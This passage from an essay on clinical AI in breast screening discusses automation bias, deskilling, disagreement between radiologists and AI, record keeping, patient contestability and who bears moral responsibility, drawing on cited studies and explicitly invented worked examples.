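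Radiologists also have little time. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and that the shortfall may reach 40% by 2028. Reading the 7,000 cleared mammograms would take about 31 hours at the speed PRAIM's radiologists read mammograms tagged normal, and 58 hours at the speed they read those without a tag or alert. A manager who allows only 31 hours therefore largely determines how closely the radiologist will look.

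### Not knowing where the AI is weak

A radiologist could use her time better if she knew which scans the AI tends to get wrong, but she often cannot find out. *Beyond the Algorithm* cites an analysis of radiology AI on the European market, which found that public documentation often did not describe the training data or the product's limitations.

Such gaps can matter for identifiable groups of patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined mammograms from women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers still in the breast. Eighteen of these women developed cancer after radiologists had read their mammograms as normal, and the AI had marked the right place in only three cases. Some of the cancers may not have been visible, but a radiologist who knew this result would not be much reassured by a low AI score for such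 a patient.

An AI system's accuracy can also change when it moves to a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when NHS sites ran Google's mammography AI on live cases, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold needed adjusting. Clinicians see one patient at a time, which makes such a problem hard for them to notice. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who later did so found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes.

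### Combining two opinions

Radiologists can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues paid 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without the AI's estimate of the probability of disease (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, the latest analysis of an experiment they first described in 2023). The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when they gave a very low probability of disease and reduced it when they gave an intermediate one. The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

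Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists put too little weight on the AI's estimate compared with their own, and wrongly treated the two as independent although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 4% of cancers. If they struggle with the same faint tumours, they could both miss as many as 20%. A radiologist who sees nothing and then learns that the AI also found nothing may therefore be much more confident than she should be that the patient has no cancer.

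This is compatible with automation bias, because a radiologist can rely on the AI too little on average and still follow it when it is wrong. She needs to be able to recognize those cases, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports some encouraging evidence about this. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, with either an AI or another radiologist as first reader. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading. Telling the second readers whether the first reader was human or AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

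The advantage came mostly from rejecting the AI's false alarms. Across human and AI first readers, the second readers corrected 49% of false alarms but only 38% of missed cancers (20 of 52). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologists had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures, which may have made them more sceptical than most users. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the AI.

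### Losing the skill to check

A radiologist can catch what the AI overlooks only if she can still find disease without its help. The main evidence that AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection, and counted only procedures done without it. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher.

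The study had no control group, and Sánchez notes that seasonal variation or a change in the kinds of patients could explain the fall. In a published reply, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov cited earlier research on automation bias and the difficulty of verifying a machine's output. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said that one side of the ethical debate could ask "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other could answer that an unsupervised AI might repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

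A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but after it was removed their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

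This weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't settle it. For the experienced doctors, a fall to roughly 23%, close to the Polish result, is still within the margin of error. The Norwegian trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, so its figures would not have shown a loss of skill at finding the smallest ones. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Finally, the Polish doctors kept using AI for some patients, and people who usually have help may look less carefully without it.

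In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) warns of a different problem, "never-skilling", in which trainees who have AI from the beginning never develop certain skills. This is plausible, but the Norwegian results for inexperienced doctors do not support it so far.

### Designs that help

The simplest safeguard is for the radiologist to read the scan before she sees the AI's result. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains that this lets her search systematically as usual, whereas marks that are visible from the start may change how she searches. Wu recommends reading first for trainees, and Pesapane recommends it in general in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* PRAIM's safety-net alerts followed this order, but its "normal" tags did not. Reading first takes time, though, and it will not help a radiologist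 who finds a cancer and then dismisses it because of the AI's result.

Showing people how uncertain the AI is can also help. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had members of the public judge whether statements were true or false. When people had to decide every case, they were significantly more accurate if they saw the AI's probability estimate, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well. They still relied on the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases then added almost nothing to accuracy.

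The chest X-ray experiment led to a similar conclusion: most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist using AI. This fits badly with MASAI, where radiologists using AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it. MASAI deserves more weight for breast screening because it counted cancers found in real patients with current software, while the X-ray experiment used an AI model from 2019 and measured agreement with specialists.

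Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, are a doubtful safeguard. Pesapane warns that they show where the AI found something but not why, and that they can make a wrong result more convincing. Training has limits too. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training reasoned less accurately when a chatbot gave them wrong advice, although the trial did not compare them with untrained doctors.

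Feedback is more promising because radiologists can learn from it where their own system fails. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line each time they overrule the AI or change their minds because of it. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted by Hall, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, since software updates can change how well it works. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias. Accountability might persuade a radiologist to look again if she has time, but she still wouldn't learn from it which cancers the AI misses.

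### What checking 7,000 cleared mammograms yields

These catch rates can go into the reading rule from the previous section. Suppose a radiologist reads the 7,000 cleared mammograms, 3 of which contain cancer, and needlessly recalls 2% of the 6,997 healthy women, or about 140. If she catches a share r of the cancers, she finds 3r of them, with 140/(3r) needless recalls and 7,000/(3r) readings for each one found. If a needless recall is again treated as equal to 50 readings, the check is worthwhile only when missing a cancer is at least as bad as the number of extra readings in the last column of the table.

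| Share of the AI's misses caught | Cancers found | Needless recalls per cancer found | Readings per cancer found | Break-even cost of a miss, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 47 | 2,300 | 4,700 |
| 71% | 2.1 | 66 | 3,300 | 6,600 |
| 39% | 1.2 | 120 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 33% | 1 | 140 | 7,000 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 470 | 23,000 | 47,000 |

The 71% and 39% rows use the rates Taib and colleagues found without AI and with it. Automation bias of that size would nearly double the number of mammograms radiologists read for each cancer they find. The 33% row, in which the radiologist finds one cancer and misses two, is not too pessimistic. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 mammograms tagged normal.

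The rarity of missed cancers matters even more than the reader's catch rate. Because the AI missed only three cancers, even a perfect reader would need 2,300 readings to find each one. If the AI had missed 30, a reader who caught a third of them would need only 700 readings per cancer found and would make 14 needless recalls for each. Human checking is most valuable while a hospital is still unsure how well the AI works on its own patients, and it becomes harder to justify as evidence builds that the AI misses very little.

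### A test of real control

A hospital that names a radiologist as the check on its AI should be able to answer five questions about her:

1. Does she have time to search the whole image as carefully as she would without the AI? Logged reading times will help to show this.
2. Does she know which patients and findings the AI handles badly, from data on patients and machines like her own?
3. Can she still find the disease unaided? Occasional test sessions without AI would tell.
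4. Can she overrule the AI on her own judgement, without asking permission or being penalised for falling behind?
5. What share of the AI's errors does she catch?

The last question is the hardest to answer. A hospital would need about 100 known AI misses to estimate a catch rate of 39% to within 10 percentage points, and the invented service has only 3 for every 10,000 women screened. To get enough, it would have to share cases with other hospitals or mix old mammograms with known missed cancers into the radiologist's practice sessions. Even then, the result may overstate her catch rate, because Sossavi and colleagues suspect that readers become more vigilant when a test contains many cancers. If she does poorly even on such a test, the hospital should not count on her to catch the AI's misses in ordinary work.

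## Deciding what to do when clinician and AI disagree

Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram and sees nothing suspicious, and the AI then marks a lesion. She looks again and still sees normal tissue. Or suppose she sees a small lesion and the AI has classified the mammogram as normal. Either way, one of the two results is wrong, and somebody has to decide what happens to the patient before anyone knows which.

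### A second opinion without reasons

If a colleague had disagreed with her, the radiologist would know how to proceed. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, describe this as a disagreement between peers, who have similar expertise and judge the same evidence. On the view they adopt, each peer should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own, and so become less confident. The two then exchange reasons. One may change the other's mind by pointing out that the shadow was already there three years ago, or they may agree that they need another test.

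Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system cannot be a peer in this sense. It offers no reasons for its diagnosis, and the radiologist cannot change that diagnosis by arguing with it. If she ignored the system or adjusted its settings until it agreed with her, it would no longer serve its purpose of checking her work. The burden of proof therefore falls on her alone. She must accept a finding she cannot confirm, or reject it without being able to explain why it is wrong. Kempt and Nagel doubt that explanation tools will solve this. A tool such as LIME estimates which features of the input influenced a result, but that estimate looks like a reason only after the doctor adds her own assumptions.

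The argument fits the reversed case, where the radiologist sees a lesion and the software reports "normal", better than the original one. A flag usually comes with a mark, so the radiologist can examine the marked spot and say, for example, that it is overlapping normal tissue. When the result is "normal", she can point to the lesion, but she cannot find out why the software did not flag it because there is no mark to examine.

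Some newer systems give a doctor more to examine. Language models can discuss a diagnosis and respond to objections, but *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's written explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. The paper's system, Decision2Care, diagnoses emergency patients from their records and logs the probability of every option at each step. In one patient, the probability of a blood clot in the lung rose from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can remove a test result and run the case again to see whether the diagnosis changes. The system was right in 86.5% of 546 admissions, and Bao and colleagues traced each of its four confident errors to a single imaging report. But Decision2Care works from written scan reports, so it would not help a radiologist who wants to know why an AI flagged a particular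 shadow.

### Accuracy as a reason

The radiologist may not need the AI's reasons if the AI is usually right. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it. The evidence of reliability comes from tests against known answers, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. They doubt that transparency could replace this evidence, because a program that explains a black box is itself opaque, and someone would have to show that its explanations are reliable too.

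Kempt and Nagel reply that a track record is a "global" argument, which does not settle a specific disagreement. They imagine a doctor who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel think she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it.

This seems too strict. If the colleague was right much more often than she was in such cases, it would be reckless to ignore him. She can also take responsibility for acting on his opinion, as doctors already do when they rely on tools they cannot fully explain. Kempt and Nagel themselves count an AI's agreement as confirming evidence. If agreement should make a doctor more confident, disagreement should make her less so, whether or not it comes with reasons.

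A track record can also be quite specific, as with PRAIM's safety-net alerts. Figures from Eisemann and colleagues show that at least 9% of the women whose mammograms triggered a visible alert had cancer, compared with 0.6% of all women screened. Mammograms from 8,032 women went to a consensus conference although the software had tagged them as normal, and doctors found cancer in only 0.25% of these women. A radiologist who knows these figures has good reason to take an alert seriously, and to be less sure of her own suspicion when the software tags a mammogram as normal. But the figures may not hold elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

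Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can justify a belief without justifying an action. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. The radiologist likewise has to decide how likely cancer is, and then whether that is likely enough to recall the patient.

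### How far a flag should move the radiologist

Bayes' rule answers the first part. In its simplest form,

odds of cancer after a result = odds before × (chance of that result with cancer ÷ chance of that result without cancer)

The figures in this example are invented. The AI flags 80% of cancers and 5% of healthy scans, so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 16. The radiologist flags 75% of cancers and 5% of healthy scans, so when she doesn't flag a scan, the odds fall to about a quarter of what they were. For now, the example assumes that her errors and the AI's are unrelated.

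In a screening programme, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. The radiologist clears 15 of these 60, along with 9,443 healthy women. The AI flags 12 of the 15 and about 472 of the healthy women, so a woman whom the radiologist cleared and the AI flagged has a 12 in 484 chance of cancer, or about 2.5%. In a clinic for women with symptoms, 200 of every 1,000 have cancer. The radiologist clears 50 of them and 760 healthy women, and the AI flags 40 of the 50 and 38 of the 760. In this clinic, a woman whom the radiologist cleared and the AI flagged has a 51% chance of cancer.

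| Setting | Radiologist | AI | Chance of cancer before reading | After her reading | After the AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Sees nothing | Flags | 0.6% | 0.16% | 2.5% |
| Clinic | Sees nothing | Flags | 20% | 6% | 51% |
| Screening | Sees a lesion | Normal | 0.6% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Clinic | Sees a lesion | Normal | 20% | 79% | 44% |

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that even well-trained professionals may read too much into a positive result when the disease is rare. If a radiologist took a flag from this AI to mean an 80% chance of cancer, she would be about right to act at once in the clinic, but in screening she would overestimate the risk more than thirtyfold.

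In practice, she and the AI will probably make some of the same errors. Suppose the AI flags only 40% of the cancers she misses and 5% of the healthy scans she passes. The chance of cancer after a flag falls to 1.3% in screening and 34% in the clinic. A hospital can measure this effect only by following up real disagreements. PRAIM's alerts were more likely to indicate cancer than the flags in the example, probably because the software issued them only for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms.

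### Four rules for settling the conflict

| Rule | Errors | Workload | Who can answer to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician always prevails | Her misses stand unless the AI changes her mind | Little extra | The clinician, from her own reading |
| The AI prevails in a defined class of cases | Its errors in that class stand | Falls if the AI clears scans, rises if it orders recalls | Whoever defined the class, from the AI's record |
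| A third reader decides | Fewer false alarms, but some correct flags overruled | Rises with the number of disagreements | The readers, from their discussion |
| Further tests follow | Fewer misses, but more healthy people tested | Moves from reading to testing | The clinician, from the test results |

Patients tend to want the clinician to have the final say. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, 66.8% of 229 patients wanted the doctor's diagnosis to stand in a disagreement, and 2.6% wanted the AI's. English law broadly allows this. According to *Medical negligence*, doctors have no general duty to follow AI, but a doctor who departs from a tool endorsed by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, should have a clinical reason and not just a feeling of unease. However, giving clinicians the final say protects patients only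 if clinicians can recognise their own mistakes. Automation bias can also lead clinicians to accept the AI's diagnosis when their own was right, even though they have the final say.

Letting the AI prevail works best for a class of cases in which clinicians' objections are rarely correct. If the AI's "normal" tag had stood whenever a radiologist disagreed with it in PRAIM, the programme would have held about 400 fewer consensus conferences for each additional cancer missed. Kempt and Nagel object that nobody can be responsible for a mistake if the doctor does not make her own diagnosis, although they make an exception for places that have no doctor. But somebody chose the class of cases and the threshold, and that person can show a patient how often the AI is right about scans like hers, even if nobody can explain why it was wrong about hers.

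Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", which requires another physician's opinion only when the AI contradicts the first physician. Doctors seem to like this approach. In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 108 of 160 doctors said they would ask for a third opinion even if the AI were more accurate than physicians, and only 18 would side with the AI. Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule loses some of the AI's speed and does little about a shortage of experts. It also cannot help a patient whose cancer both the doctor and the AI miss.

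The best test of a third-reader rule is *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres. An AI replaced the second reader, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which reviews every proposed recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Total reading time still fell by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

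The study followed the women for 39 months, so its count includes cancers that nobody found at the original screening. Recalling every woman flagged by either the AI or the first reader would have picked up 65.4% of all the cancers, with a specificity of 88.2%. After arbitration, the share picked up fell to 49.2% and specificity rose to 96.8%. The arbitrators spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but also cleared 117 women who had cancer or later developed it, or one for every 33 healthy women spared.

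The AI had flagged 93 of those 117 women. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93, and the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly in 48 of these and none in the other 36. The arbitrators had some reason to be sceptical, but they also dismissed many marks that were in the right place. The AI arrangement detected 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, which was not significantly different from the 7.6 detected by two human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* had reported a 17.7% increase in detection in a simulation with the same version of the software. The two studies used different sets of women, but it looks as though human arbitration removed much of the benefit. Arbitrators might do better if they knew how often such disagreements turn out to be cancer.

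Further tests add evidence from outside the disputed image. An ultrasound or MRI scan can also give the radiologist a reason she can explain to the patient. *Medical negligence* suggests that a doctor may have a duty to investigate further if the stakes are grave and the AI's result has no discernible rationale. Testing everyone the AI flags would be sensible in the invented clinic, where about half of the disputed patients have cancer. In the screening programme, it would mean testing 39 healthy women for each one with cancer. A third reader is therefore worth having in screening, to narrow the group before testing, but may only cause delay in the clinic.

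### What the clinician should record

The record should start with the radiologist's own reading, saved before she sees the AI's result. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether she missed the lesion or saw it and deferred to the AI. The record should also include the AI's score and marks, the software version and threshold, her decision and her reason for it, and what any third reader or further test added. Her reason should be one that someone else can check, such as "Marked area unchanged since the last mammogram" rather than "Disagree with AI". PRAIM's alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, so writing a sentence about each one would not take long.

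Radiologists may fear that a lawyer will use a record of them overruling an AI's flag against them, and mock jurors have judged radiologists more harshly for missing something an AI flagged. But a missing record can also count against them. *Medical negligence* describes *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which an employer had failed to make mandatory noise measurements, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. Courts could treat a hospital that failed to keep its AI's outputs in the same way. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for screening, because a missed cancer may not come to light for two or three years.

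### What the patient needs in order to contest the result

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a right to say "I disagree" is empty unless the patient has enough information to make a case. They think patients should be able to contest the AI's use of their data, its possible biases, its performance, and how work is divided between it and the clinicians. They list 13 pieces of information a patient might need, including who labelled the training data, what alternatives there are to the diagnosis, and who is legally responsible for it. Developers and hospitals must be able to supply all of this. Most patients will not ask for it, but every patient should at least be told that the clinician used advice from an AI.

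Explanation software will not answer many of the questions patients are likely to ask. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, expect patients to want to know what the AI advised and why the doctor did or did not follow it. Most explanation tools show which features a system generally uses to classify patients, not the doctor's reasons. A good record of the disagreement would be more useful. Ploug and Holm also say that a patient who believes the result is wrong may need a second opinion as well as an explanation.

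A patient with a missed cancer has a harder problem, because a normal report gives her no reason to ask questions. In the NHS study, about 3% of the women whom the arbitrators cleared had cancer or developed it within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women. *Medical negligence* considers telling patients about conflicting recommendations, but warns that they are not equipped to judge between a doctor and a machine. But a woman can decide whether a 3% risk is worth another test without knowing who was right about her mammogram, and a hospital could offer such women an earlier next screening.

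The law gives patients only limited help. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* explains that EU data protection law lets people contest an automated decision, which goes further than asking for a human to intervene. *The Right to Explanation in AI* examines Quebec's health information law, which entitles patients to the main reasons for a decision and a chance to give their observations to someone who can review it. But the Quebec law covers only decisions "based exclusively on automated processing". A report signed by a radiologist would probably not qualify, even if she had simply accepted the AI's result. Her patient could then have a weaker right to an explanation than a patient whose scan was analysed only by AI.

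## Should the clinician keep final moral responsibility?

When a radiologist signs a report, she usually becomes the person who must answer for it, however much of the reading the AI did. *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) quotes the International Code of Medical Ethics, which requires physicians to "take responsibility for their individual medical decisions". England's National Health Service similarly reserves the final decision for a healthcare professional in its guidance on AI, and that professional may be legally accountable for a decision that an AI supported, according to *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). Developers tend to agree. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives) cites an IBM consultant who said that the company's Watson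 system "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do".

Ethicists are a little more divided. *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Goisauf and Cano Abadía, 2022) reviewed 56 papers and found that some authors want to keep humans "in the loop", while others worry that there are too few people to check everything.

Most of these statements are about who has the authority to make the final decision. It takes a further argument to show that this person should also take the blame when the AI is wrong.

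### Arguments for the clinician's responsibility

One argument appeals to the patient's need for somebody to hold to account:

1. A patient whose cancer went unreported deserves an answer from someone who can give reasons, apologise and accept blame.
2. An AI system cannot do any of these things.
3. The clinician who signed the report can.
4. Therefore the clinician should keep final moral responsibility for the report.

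The first two premises are hard to dispute, and they fit what patients say they want. But the third is true of other people too. The manager who bought the system and the engineers who tested it can also give reasons and apologise, and they may know more about why it failed. In a screening programme, the patient may never have met the radiologist. The argument shows that somebody must answer to the patient, and that the clinician is often well placed to do so, but not that she deserves blame, because people can owe an explanation for harm that was not their fault.

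Another argument starts from what clinicians know about their patients:

1. A good medical decision depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes, which general rules and stored data capture only in part.
2. The clinician can take these into account, and the AI mostly cannot.
3. Whoever makes the judgement that settles a decision should be responsible for it.
4. Therefore the clinician should be responsible for the final decision.

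Lawton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes on the basis of coded records. The clinician may choose a different treatment after talking to the patient. Knowing the context can also expose an AI's mistake. Smith and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which no hospital used. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so aggressively that few died. A doctor should know that sending a pneumonia patient with asthma home could be fatal.

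This is a good argument about treatment but a weaker one about reading images. The patient's wishes have no bearing on whether her mammogram shows a tumour. Her clinical history can help, as it did in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but a screening radiologist may have little of it. The argument is therefore a better reason to make the clinician responsible for deciding on a biopsy than for the AI's misreading.

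A third argument concerns the duty of care:

1. By accepting a patient, a clinician takes on a duty of care.
2. She could transfer that duty only to someone able to accept it, and software cannot accept a duty.
3. She therefore keeps the duty when she uses AI.
4. Therefore she is responsible if the AI's error harms the patient.

A clinician's duty of care does not make her responsible for every harm to a patient, because it requires only reasonable care, which sometimes fails to prevent harm. A doctor who prescribes a contaminated drug has not neglected her patient if she had no reason to suspect the factory. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci defends a stronger version of the argument for clinician responsibility, in which whoever delegates a task to an AI stays responsible for the outcome. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, illustrate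 his view with a hospital that has a computer run a lottery for scarce resources. The hospital is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. But Lang and colleagues point out that the hospital had already decided to hold a lottery and delegated only the draw. A radiologist uses the AI's result to reach a decision, so the AI affects the decision itself.

A clinician can keep a duty without being the only one who has it. Smith and colleagues argue that a company designing software to influence clinical decisions takes on its own duty of care to the patients affected.

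The remaining argument is about consequences:

1. People take more care when others will hold them responsible.
2. The clinician's care is the patient's last protection against the AI's errors.
3. Therefore making the clinician fully responsible protects patients.

*Find the Gap* gives a philosophical basis for something like the first premise. It draws on the view that holding people responsible is justified because it helps them become more responsible agents. If that is right, blame could be worthwhile even when the clinician's control was imperfect. But whether full responsibility makes clinicians more accurate is an empirical question, and there is now an experiment on it.

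### Testing whether responsibility improves diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups. After they excluded nine who failed attention checks, 96 remained, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. For each case, they rated their confidence in their diagnosis, then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2). They could revise their diagnosis if ChatGPT's was different.

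The control group received no statement about responsibility. A second group read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", saw prompts about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Arrangement | Accuracy of final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
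|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 0.592 | | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 0.596 | +0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 0.717 | +0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 |

The last column compares how confident physicians were with how often they were right, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better.

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. This counts against the idea that full responsibility makes clinicians much more careful, though the groups were small and the confidence interval includes an improvement of nearly ten percentage points. The control group also consisted of practising doctors, who probably assumed they were responsible for their diagnoses without being told. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of stating the rule,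 and we cannot infer from it what would happen if doctors really had no responsibility.

Equal sharing is more worrying because the physicians' confidence was clearly a worse guide to whether they were right, although the fall in accuracy could be due to chance. Liu and Wu suggest that the physicians may have felt less responsible and left some of the thinking to the AI, but did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

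The prompts clearly helped, but it is harder to establish why. Physicians in this group changed their diagnoses about as often as those in the equal-sharing group, but their final diagnoses were correct far more often. Perhaps the reminder of responsibility made them weigh the disagreement more carefully. A prompt that only asked them to look again might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one.

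The results may not carry over to radiology. The cases contained no images, and a wrong answer could not harm anyone. Reading a statement on a screen is also a poor substitute for expecting to face a patient or a court. The physicians knew which arrangement they were working under. Over months of real work, they might start to ignore the prompts. Liu and Wu specified their analysis before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. Prompts that appear when the radiologist and the AI disagree also would not help a patient whose cancer both have missed.

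Even so, the experiment weakens the case for holding clinicians fully responsible as a safety measure. A hospital may do more to make clinicians careful by changing what they see when they disagree with the AI than by telling them they are fully responsible.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In 2019, the researcher M.C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system that other people also helped to shape. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but this person protects the technology and its makers. Smith and colleagues argue that the usual rule puts clinicians in this position, because they bear the consequences of following or ignoring a recommendation that the developer sells.

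Lawton and colleagues similarly argue that, in law, a clinician can become a "liability sink" who absorbs liability for an AI's errors without real control over them. They compare the clinician to a driver who must take over from a self-driving system moments before a crash. Clinicians attract claims partly because they are easier to sue. A patient who sues the manufacturer must prove a defect in opaque software, while a negligence claim against the clinician requires less evidence, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay. Lawton is head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

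Clinicians may still have reason to complain when their employer pays, because the claim against the employer usually depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Smith and colleagues note that a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally even if it costs her no money. Lawton and colleagues add that doctors involved in errors sometimes suffer depression, post-traumatic stress or worse. Learning what went wrong often helps them recover, but they can learn little from an opaque AI.

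Smith and colleagues base their charge of unfairness on two conditions for responsibility, that the person acted voluntarily and that they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The developer meets both. Nobody forced it to sell the system, and it can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that some clinicians will accept its errors. The clinician's choice may be less free. A national body may have endorsed the system, her hospital may have paid for it, her insurer may expect her to use it, and the patient may have asked for it. A warning from the developer to check every result does not pass all the responsibility to her, because the developer can foresee that clinicians will check imperfectly.

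They also describe a dilemma. The developer tells the clinician that the AI notices things she cannot, and that she must catch its mistakes. She is at fault if she follows a wrong result or rejects a correct one, but she has no way of telling which results are correct.

The last claim is too strong for radiology. A radiologist can examine the image herself, and she may know how often the AI is right about similar scans. The reader study by Taib and colleagues better supports the charge of unfairness. Readers in that study missed cancers they could find unaided because the AI had not flagged them. A radiologist in that position might well have caught the cancer if her hospital had not given her the AI. It would be unfair to treat her miss as an ordinary lapse of attention and ignore the hospital's decision.

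Smith and colleagues argue that developers should share responsibility for errors that a clinician could not reasonably detect. They would still blame a clinician who made a reckless decision or followed a glaringly dangerous recommendation. They also warn that if clinicians must bear all the responsibility, their safest course is to refuse to use AI, and patients would then lose whatever benefit it offers. This could be a serious loss, since radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers with AI than without it.

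### Designs that leave more of the decision to the clinician

Lawton and colleagues think a different design could make it fairer to hold the clinician responsible. In the standard design, the AI recommends an answer and the clinician accepts it or replaces it with her own. The AI could instead predict the effects of each option, or highlight the most important data, and leave the clinician and patient to decide together. For the patient with diabetes, it might estimate the risk of a heart attack under each treatment without recommending one. In a more ambitious version, a language model would talk to the patient directly, ask about her worries over starting insulin, and explain its advice to the clinician much as a colleague would.

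The clinician still makes the final decision in both designs. Lawton and colleagues argue that she can accept liability for it more comfortably because she understands it and has a real part in making it. If the AI's information was faulty, the manufacturer should be liable for that under reformed product liability law.

These designs suit treatment decisions better than image reading. As Lawton and colleagues observe, most radiology AI already highlights areas and suggests possible diagnoses without completing the report. The readers in Taib's study used software of this kind, and it still misled them when it highlighted nothing. Smith and colleagues argue that a clinician who receives only probabilities, and cannot check how the system calculated them, faces much the same dilemma as with a recommendation. Removing the recommendation may therefore give her little more control, particularly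 if she still has only a few seconds for each scan.

### Authority that must serve the patient

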